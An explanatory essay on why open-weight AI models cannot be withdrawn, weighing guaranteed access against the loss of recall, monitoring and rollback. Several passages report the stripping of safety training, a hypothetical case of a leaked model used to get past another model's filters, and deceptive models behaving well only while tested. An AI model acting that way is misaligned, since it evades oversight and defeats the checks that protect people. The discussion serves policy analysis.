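# Why open-weight AI models cannot be withdrawn: guaranteed access for users and the lost power to recall

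## What a developer can still do after releasing a model

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a computer then combines them with what a user types to work out a reply. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the weights of two models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the smaller one as having 20.9 billion weights in a file of 12.8 gibibytes. It runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single data-centre processor.

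In a closed deployment, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its partners control, and users reach the model only as a service. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Users of an open model are therefore assured that the same model will stay available and unchanged, but its developer cannot take it out of use, however dangerous it turns out to be. People who build and regulate AI disagree about whether continuity for users matters more than the developer's ability to recall a model.

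The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next comes use through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, and then through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. At all these levels, the developer keeps the weights. At the open-weight level, where the report places Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, the developer releases them. Publishing the training data and code as well helps researchers but doesn't change who can stop the model. Some developers give weights only to approved applicants, which limits the number of recipients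 and gives the developer a record of who they are, but each recipient still has a complete working copy.

### The levers, one at a time

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue against publishing the weights of the most capable systems. They list what a developer can do with a model it hosts, from monitoring how people use it to shutting it down, and argue that once someone downloads the model, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. This is largely correct, but it needs a qualification about who gains those controls.

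Monitoring matters most because several of the other controls depend on it. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer or its partners run, so the developer can look for patterns of abuse. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells hosted access and has an interest in that conclusion, but its technical reasoning is correct, because a copy on a private machine need not send usage data to anyone. The developer of an open-weight model can only guess at misuse from indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions that people post in public.

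*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operator of an API can authenticate users and block them at any time. A downloaded copy of a model has no login, so the developer cannot ban a user by closing an account.

A developer can also limit what a model does for a given customer, but only while the developer hosts it. When OpenAI (2020) announced its first API, it required a review of each application before launch and listed caps on input and output length among the constraints that can make a use safer. Anyone running a private copy sets those caps themselves, limited only by their hardware.

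Developers also steer a hosted model with system instructions, which the service places before every conversation. Rewriting them is probably the quickest way to fix a deployed model's behaviour, because it doesn't change the weights and can take effect with the next request. Whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system instructions instead of the developer. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow system instructions over all other messages when they conflict, so in practice the models give priority to whoever runs them.

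Filters are separate programs that screen requests to a model and its replies. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, and Tse and colleagues think this is worthwhile because it helps prevent accidents and deters unsophisticated abusers. But in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Only safeguards built into the weights are sure to travel with the file, and anyone who has the file can change those too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

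Rollback means replacing the deployed version of a model with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Casper and colleagues compare that case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no way to roll back and which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Anyone who downloads a model chooses which version to run, and can go back from a safer release to a less safe one as easily as they can move to the safer one.

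A developer can still deprecate a model, which means retiring it on a planned date, for any reason. A hosted model becomes unavailable on that date. Deprecating a downloadable model may end updates and support, but people who have downloaded it can keep running it.

Companies that host an open model for customers often hold the powers its developer has lost. They can log use, ban users, filter content and discontinue the model, much as the developer of a closed model can. Many users depend on such hosts because of the price of hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight processors at roughly $25,000 apiece, so users who can't afford this have to rent the model or the machines. Those who rent therefore have less certain access than the word "open" suggests, and criminals who rent are easier to cut off. This is of limited help to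 the developer, which has little control over the host beyond the licence. A customer whom one host turns away can also try another, or find the money for hardware.

### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawal here means ending the supply of a model, whether by switching off a service or removing a download. Recall goes further and ends the use of copies that other people already have. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as measures that aim to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as measures that aim to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable it. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, an attempt at recall would seem to count as a recall even if it had no chance of succeeding.

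A developer can end all use of a closed model by shutting down the service, because no customer has a copy. Once an open model's weights are up for public download, Bengio and colleagues write, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Each download is a full copy that works without the original, and the person who made it may have passed it on to another website or stored it on an offline disk. Nobody has a list of these copies, and they have no connection back to the developer.

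### What remains after an open release

A developer that regrets releasing a model can take down the official download, as some publishers have done, or a hosting site can remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another source. It does little to stop a determined person if anyone has saved the file or posted it elsewhere.

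The developer can also publish a better version. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open one cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already made the same point about patches. Some users may refuse a fix out of ill will, but others may skip it because installing a new version takes work and may disrupt software built around the old one. Open models also tend to be modified repeatedly, with one group fine-tuning another's variant and posting the result. A fix to the original does not reach these variants unless each maintainer redoes the work on the corrected base. Tse and colleagues worry about this particularly where a large share of applications depend on a few base models, because one unfixed flaw then turns up in all of them.

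Lastly, a developer can enforce its licence, but many licences don't restrict how a model is used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 top models and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, most of them Apache 2.0, which the paper interprets as allowing no limits on downstream use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, which has little legal force if that interpretation is correct. A further 17.8% of the models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, but such rules tend to disappear as models change hands. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found models under the fully permissive MIT licence that were derived from models whose licences barred commercial use. The study concluded that pressure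 towards openness influences developers more than fear of legal enforcement does.

Researchers have developed watermarks for weights and ways to infer which base model a variant descends from. These might help with enforcement, but only when someone can examine a copy. Tse and colleagues also note that people can defeat both with some effort.

None of these measures affects a copy on a disconnected machine. Its holder no longer needs the download page, will not see the new version without looking for it, and can break the licence unobserved.

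### One fact behind both consequences

Suppose a developer publishes a model. A hospital downloads it to summarise patients' records on its own servers, and a criminal downloads it to write fraudulent messages. A year later, the developer discovers that the model is far better at deceiving people than its tests had shown, so it removes the download and publishes a corrected version. Both users can keep running the original, which the hospital's doctors have tested and know. The hospital may well install the correction after checking it, but the criminal has every reason not to, so the correction is likely to reach only the user who posed no danger. If the developer had offered the model only as a service, it could have cut off both users in an afternoon, or only the criminal if its monitoring had caught him. But the hospital would then have depended on the developer's willingness to keep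 serving it.

No terms of open release could have guaranteed access to the hospital without also guaranteeing it to the criminal. Both hold a working copy that the developer cannot reach, so both keep their access if the developer changes its mind. Solaiman and colleagues count stable access to the same version among the benefits of running a model locally, and in the same passage count the difficulty of monitoring it among the risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, that also combine benefits and risks. They are broader access, easier customisation, local use, the inability to rescind access, and the inability to monitor or moderate use.

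### GPT-2 and the idea of releasing in stages

The worry predates today's familiar chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full weights and published only a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was concerned people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that the company revised its stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release". The term now covers any plan that offers a model to few users, or only as a service, before publishing its weights. For GPT-2 it meant publishing ever larger versions while outside researchers studied the risks. The full model came out in November. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by then, but conceded that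 it could not be aware of all threats.

Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. In August, OpenAI had just released the 774-million-parameter version, the largest so far, and said that malicious use of it or a partner's findings could still change the plan for the full model. Staging protected only the versions that were still unpublished, because OpenAI could not recall a version after releasing it.

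OpenAI justified the steps partly on the basis of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. In May it judged that many others could already train a model similar to the version it was about to publish, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of the much stronger GPT-3 and sold access through its API. It said this felt safer than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". But withholding weights works only as long as they stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service began.

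OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025, when it said that it could not add protections or revoke access after release. Developers who favour open weights have also begun to stage their releases. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

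## The case that access should be impossible to take away

Staged release leaves a developer free to change its mind. People who depend on a model may see that freedom as the problem, since whatever they build on the model lasts only as long as the developer keeps serving it. For them, publishing the weights is valuable because the developer can no longer decide who keeps using the model. Ben Brooks makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce.

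### A promise no one can break

Brooks calls a closed developer's assurances of privacy or access "parchment guarantees", and says that open models give "technical assurances" instead. A promise never to withdraw a model is fully credible only if the developer has lost the power to withdraw it. A company that promises to keep a hosted model running can still switch it off, and might do so if the model becomes too expensive to serve, new owners care less about the promise, or a government orders it to stop. Customers have to guess at these risks when they decide whether to build on the model, unless they hold the weights themselves.

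Critics could reply that most customers don't need a fully credible promise of access. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hosted model has a 5% chance of disappearing each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If a contract with heavy penalties cut the yearly chance to 1%, the ten-year figure would rise to about 90%. Many businesses would accept that risk, especially if the contract compensated them for losing the model. A contract could also require the developer to deposit the weights with a third party, who would give them to the customer, but not to the public, if the service ended. Software buyers have long made such arrangements for source code.

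A bank can negotiate contract penalties for losing access to a model, but a student or a small charity has to accept the standard terms. Even when compensation is due, it doesn't bring the model back, and a supplier may owe nothing if the law forces it to withdraw the model. The commitment argument is therefore strongest for users with little bargaining power, and against threats from outside the contract, such as a legal order.

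Publishing weights commits a developer to sharing one version of a model, but not the next. Brooks himself reports that Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

A developer also cannot guarantee that a model will stay legal to use. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. A ban could not delete anyone's copy, but a hospital would presumably obey it and a criminal would not, so irrevocable access is less secure for people who follow the law than for people who don't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opposed a ban partly because people who misuse models for attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

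### Keeping one version still

Some users need a model that stays the same, and for them an improved version can be almost as disruptive as a shutdown. The standard example is Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to write code and had offered as a free beta since 2021. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex three days later.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the damage to research in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which they thought was probably an undercount. Anyone checking those papers would now have to use a different model and, if the results differed, could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the new model behaved differently. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but it was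 worse than Codex in some settings.

After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would "continue to support [Codex] for researchers", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access was for a limited period of unstated length, so OpenAI was still free to end it.

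The shutdown also worried developers. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, thought three days' notice was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. A reader of the AI Snake Oil article raised a less obvious problem. Many companies use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers so software can sort documents or find similar ones. Different models produce different numbers, so a company that loses its model may have to reprocess its entire archive, even if the old model was good enough.

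Products that need certification face a similar difficulty. An assessor tests one version of a medical tool, for example, and the results may not hold for another. If the supplier changes or retires the model the tool runs on, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests or take the product off the market. The risk continued after Codex: in June 2026, a US government order took two Claude models offline for almost three weeks, and planning ahead with Anthropic would not have kept a trial or an experiment on them going.

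To repeat an experiment, a second research team needs the same software and settings as well as the published weights, because models often choose words partly at random and small differences in calculation can change a reply. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a program that reorders search results by relevance, starting from public data instead of another group's open weights. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if others could rebuild it from public materials by following published steps. An open-weight model with secret training data fails that test because others can't rebuild it, even though they can repeat experiments on it indefinitely.

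The most serious objection to frozen versions is that their flaws remain. A medical model that gives outdated advice will go on giving it, and a model that attackers have learned to trick will stay vulnerable. Defenders of open weights can answer that nobody has to stay on the old version. A hospital with its own copy can choose when to adopt a correction, whereas a customer of a hosted service has to change when the supplier does. This is a good answer when a flaw mainly harms whoever runs the model, but not when it harms other people, as when a criminal ignores a correction.

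Longer support periods would also solve much of the problem. At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted its handling of Codex with ordinary software, where companies usually give months or even years of notice. A ten-year guarantee would outlast many products. It would help science less, because someone may have reason to doubt a paper decades after it appears, and few companies can credibly promise to be running the same model by then. The case for permanent availability is therefore stronger for research than for certified products, where a supplier and a manufacturer can agree on an end date.

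### Independence from suppliers and their governments

Governments have their own reasons to want models that nobody can take away. Most countries think of sovereignty over a model as being able to run, change and govern it at home without relying on a foreign company's API or licence terms, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Open weights offer much of this at a fraction of the cost of training a model. CNAS tracks state-backed projects that aim to make countries more self-reliant in AI, and of the 25 national model projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama.

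The June shutdown was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The next day, Z.AI used the argument for guaranteed access to promote its GLM-5.2 model, which it released under the permissive MIT licence as something any company could download and run in any country. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese institutions also worry that foreign providers could cut off their access. The Jamestown Foundation notes that holding the weights prevents this and lets China's government, banks and military run models offline on classified data.

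Sceptics reply that free weights can also create dependence. The Brussels think tank CFG warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it merely swaps one dependency for another. Another article in Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. The equipment was cheap, but Ethiopia then needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could not do without. The comparison is fair for the chips, tools and updates that surround a model, but less so for the model itself, since a country that has saved the weights can keep running them on any suitable hardware it can get.

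Permanent access to a model may become less useful if newer models are harder to get, and rules that China proposed in October 2026 could have that effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft, proposed on 16 October with public consultation until 15 November, would control exports of 23 AI technologies. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so foreign users would keep the Chinese models they have. New models that contain restricted technology could need a licence, though the ministry promised a simplified process for open-source exports. The proposal does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. If the final rules follow the draft, a Chinese developer may find it easier to offer foreigners a hosted model than to release its weights to them.

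In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open weights. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), China's commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release.

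A country that relies on foreign open weights can't lose the models it already has, but it can stop receiving newer ones. This hardly matters for some work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the state of the art, and the adapted model translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Newer models matter more for defending computer networks, because attackers will use them even if the defender can't.

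Some governments have decided that downloading models isn't enough and are training their own. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40% of the national model projects it tracks now train from scratch, and that more countries are doing so because they fear losing access to foreign providers. They give up capability by doing this. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

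CNAS wants Washington to calm these fears by making access to American AI more predictable and reliable. That might persuade allies to keep buying, and long-term agreements between governments could help. But a government has the same commitment problem as a company. If it can impose export controls within a day, it will struggle to convince anyone that it never will.

### Power over what everyone may use

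Even users who trust their own supplier might worry about its power over everyone else. Whoever can recall a model from all its users decides what all of them may use. Even if the supplier never recalls a model, customers may avoid uses that could annoy it. Brooks describes a future of "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent their tools from a few companies. The market is already concentrated, which fits this concern. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), though its author works for Reflection, an AI company that publicly backs open weights.

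One answer is that three rival companies have less power over customers than a single ruler would, because none of them can withdraw the others' models. A customer who loses one service can move to another, though switching takes some effort. Governments could require companies to make switching easier, or use competition law against companies that act together. None of this would protect customers from a government that ordered all three to stop service, and such an order is easier to enforce when only a few companies hold the weights.

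Another answer is to limit the power to withdraw models without abolishing it. Most people accept that a regulator can recall a dangerous medicine, provided that it gives reasons and the manufacturer can appeal. Governments could similarly require AI developers to publish their reasons for any withdrawal, give notice except in emergencies, and allow challenges to the decision. These rules would address much of the objection to private control. But they depend on courts and officials behaving well, and people who want irrevocable access often want it as protection against officials who behave badly.

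Open weights also disperse less power than the feudal comparison suggests. They free users from the maker of the current model, but the few organisations that can afford to train the next one still decide whether to share it. Brooks acknowledges that frontier models may become so expensive that only companies with other large sources of income will give them away, and perhaps only for a time.

The most important objection is that spreading control over a model also spreads whatever harm people can do with it. In August 2025 Brooks dismissed this fairly quickly, arguing that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That premise has become harder to defend. By October 2026, AsiaOne was reporting that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing as well as Washington. The warning about concentrated power can stand even if models are dangerous,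 but Brooks's conclusion that developers should publish frontier models by default requires the harm to be small or manageable.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Support for open weights became much more visible in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions on Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir published an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which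 do sell such access, signed that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

The letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues mainly from competition, lower costs and American leadership. It comes closest to arguing for continued access in a short passage on customer control, which says that organisations don't want to be locked into one provider or "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". It doesn't mention retired models, the need to replicate research, or suppliers cutting customers off. It lists the loss of control after release among the "real and distinct risks" of open weights. The signatories ask the government to tolerate releases that can't be recalled for the sake of other benefits, whereas Brooks counts assured access as a benefit in itself. That may explain how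 OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed.

Amodei replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and he agreed that open weights give customers more control. He disagreed with the signatories about safety, because developers cannot withdraw weights after release and wide access might help attackers more than defenders. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

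The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, goes on to accuse Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Writing on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and expects one of them to become the base for a new generation of software. He argues that American restrictions would only ensure that developers built on foreign models. Another critic, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government shut down its most powerful model.

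Masnick has a point about distillation, because a crackdown would probably weaken the best open models. By Amodei's own account, distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. But "everything" is an exaggeration, since Amodei's tests would apply to closed models too and would exempt less capable ones. The Linux comparison also works better for continuity than for safety. Companies can build on Linux for decades partly because no owner can take it away. But an old copy of a very capable model might give its holder a dangerous ability that others lack, which an old copy of an operating system rarely does.

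## The case for keeping the power to withdraw a model

How dangerous an old copy is depends on what people later learn about the model. People who want developers to keep the power to withdraw a model therefore stress that a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but can't take them back after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to handle advanced open models, says they "come with no undo button".

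If a developer only hosts a model that would have been safe to publish, people go without the weights for a while, but the developer can correct the mistake at any time by publishing them. If it publishes a model that turns out to be dangerous, the harm can continue for as long as anyone has a copy and a machine to run it on. A developer that is unsure which kind of model it has should therefore risk publishing too late rather than too early.

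In practice, a decision to withhold a model's weights can't always be reversed. The developer can go bankrupt or delete the weights before publishing them, or find that keeping them secret is more profitable. Users who would gain from publication can't force it, because the choice belongs to the developer. Waiting can also do lasting damage, for example if a country comes to depend on a foreign service because it had no model to download. The argument holds only if the possible harm from publishing is large compared with these drawbacks and the developer is likely to learn something important after release.

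### What a developer cannot know on release day

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, give two reasons to expect such surprises. The first is that tests before release miss some dangers. People use a general-purpose model in far more ways than testers can try, and some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other software or with determined attackers. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. This worry was speculative in 2023, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

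The other reason is that people keep improving a model after its release. They connect it to new tools, find better ways to instruct it, or build it into agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Even a perfect test on release day would measure only what the model could do with the methods known at the time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes the same point about later integrations and uses.

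Toolformer, which O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example of adding tools, documents an open-weight model gaining an ability after its release. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer group, published the weights of GPT-J, a fairly small language model. About twenty months later, researchers at Meta trained it to use outside tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Its score on one set of school maths problems rose from under 8% to about 40%. GPT-3, which is more than twenty times larger but had no tools, scored about 14%. Nobody could have measured this ability in 2021, because the method did not exist yet.

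The case shows that a new method can greatly improve an old open model, but not that it can make the model dangerous, since better arithmetic is harmless. There is less evidence for dangers discovered late, and the three incidents that O'Brien and colleagues work through are all hypothetical. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because years of open releases without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety for models as capable as those already released, though much weaker evidence for stronger ones.

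### Withdrawal as incident response

O'Brien and his co-authors wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, when most work on catastrophic risk focused on testing models before release. They borrowed their approach from cybersecurity, where companies assume that some attacks will succeed and rehearse their response. A "deployment correction" is any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use, from banning one user to destroying the weights.

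The developer does most of the work before anything goes wrong. It lists the ways its model could contribute to a catastrophe and decides what evidence would trigger a response to each, such as signs that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It settles who has the authority to act and reserves the right to restrict access in its customer contracts. It also agrees on fallbacks, such as an older model or human operators, with customers for whom a sudden outage could lead to deaths.

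After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and retests it regularly. If an alert is real, the developer first tries to contain the damage and then to fix the cause. In the pathogen example, it could close the user's account at once and later retrain the model so that it no longer helps with such designs. Containment fails if the user has already passed the design on, but retraining still stops the model from helping the next person. Before restoring full service, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, and works out why its original checks missed the problem.

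One of the paper's hypothetical incidents shows why it recommends a range of measures instead of a single off switch. A company raises its limit on how many prompts customers can send per hour. This makes long-running agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with critical needs, such as emergency services. After several months of identifying the culprits and tightening its controls, it raises the limit again.

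None of this works for a model that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". In another of their incidents, a model's weights leak, and people use the model to devise prompts that get past the filters of a stronger, closed model, which starts to give out instructions for making airborne rabies. The closed model's developer withdraws it, trains its defences against a copy of the leaked model, and eventually restores the service. Nobody can withdraw the leaked model, so the closed model's developer has to interrupt its own service because of another developer's leak.

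Their first recommendation is that developers of the most capable models keep control over access, and that policymakers explore whether they could require this for high-risk models. They also see cloud companies as a partial substitute for recall. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to these companies, so they could help find and shut down a harmful deployment even if the model is open. This might stop an operation that needs thousands of processors, but not one person with a small model on a laptop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on another substitute, tools that trace harmful models back to their origin. These could help the authorities find a culprit but would not disable the copies.

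### When the most optimistic developer decides

Several developers usually reach similar abilities at about the same time, and it takes only one of them to make an ability permanently available to everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. Even if every member wants only the common good, the group will take harmful steps too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits will act while the others hold back.

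Their example of a clear failure is the rabbit in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there, but hardly any had. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Model weights, like rabbits, multiply without any help from the person who released them.

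If N developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each developer is wrong 5% of the time, that chance is about 40% with ten developers and 64% with twenty. To reduce the risk for a group of ten to 5%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

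The curse remains if developers can undo their mistakes, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it becomes milder. If the ten developers only hosted their models, at least one would still offer a dangerous model 40% of the time, and that model might do harm before anyone noticed. Once someone did notice, the developer could withdraw it.

Real developers are not fully independent, because they use many of the same tests, read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high for developers who work in similar ways. Suppose a shared blind spot causes all ten to err at once 4% of the time, and each otherwise errs on its own about 1% of the time. Each developer is still wrong 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one publishes falls to about 14%. If the shared blind spot caused all their mistakes, the chance would be 5%, the same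 as for a single developer.

Consultation before release helps prevent individual misjudgements but is less effective against shared mistakes. If the ten developers erred independently and followed a majority vote, they would wrongly approve the model only about three times in a million. But if one faulty test fooled all of them, the vote would be wrong too. The power to withdraw a model helps with both kinds of mistake.

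Developers could also correct for the curse on their own. A developer that is more optimistic than nine capable rivals has reason to doubt its judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues show that ideally rational agents would demand stronger evidence of benefit as the group grew. But to make this correction, a developer must know why its rivals held back. A company that sells access to its models would keep the weights secret even if it thought them perfectly safe, so its restraint is weak evidence of danger.

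The usual objection to this analysis is that much historical progress came from mavericks who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that their principle of conformity, which tells people to act alone less often, might not have made the past better. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* challenges them on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier ages may have had too little independent action for other reasons. The historical record seems a good reason not to demand consensus before every open-weight release. It is a weaker guide where one failure could kill a great many people, since many useful surprises would not make up for it.

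### What Amodei asked for in July 2026

Dario Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. In 2023 he took part in a US Senate hearing that discussed how to recall dangerous AI models from the market. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026), his case against open weights is that developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. But Anthropic's response to the industry letter, published five days later, relies mainly on other arguments.

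Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and writes that Anthropic has never advocated one. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army.

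He mentions irrevocability in only one clause of the statement's body, under what he calls his secondary concern. This concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He writes that open models "potentially present a higher risk" here because safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

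None of his three requests, on chips, distillation and mandatory safety tests, would require developers to keep their weights closed or retain the ability to withdraw a model. He wants testing to determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions promising research on making them safer, some of it by Anthropic. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

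This proposal could have given more weight to the fact that open models cannot be withdrawn. If a closed model passes its tests by mistake, the developer can still withdraw it, which is a reason to set a higher pass mark for open models. Amodei asks for tests of both open and closed models but doesn't say whether the standard should differ. His remarks on biology support keeping the power to withdraw a model better than his clause on withdrawal does. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years to build. If he is right, cutting off new attackers soon after the danger was discovered would be very valuable, even if some had already got what they wanted from the model.

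### Stolen weights, unused powers and concentrated control

Withdrawing a model does not protect anyone from a thief who already has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that theft ends a developer's control just as publication does. Theft can be less harmful than publication, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason not to share it, and withdrawing the service would then still stop everyone else from using it. But if the thief posts the weights online, the developer has accepted the drawbacks of secrecy and the model is open anyway. Developers who rely on the power to withdraw therefore need security that improves as their models become more attractive to thieves.

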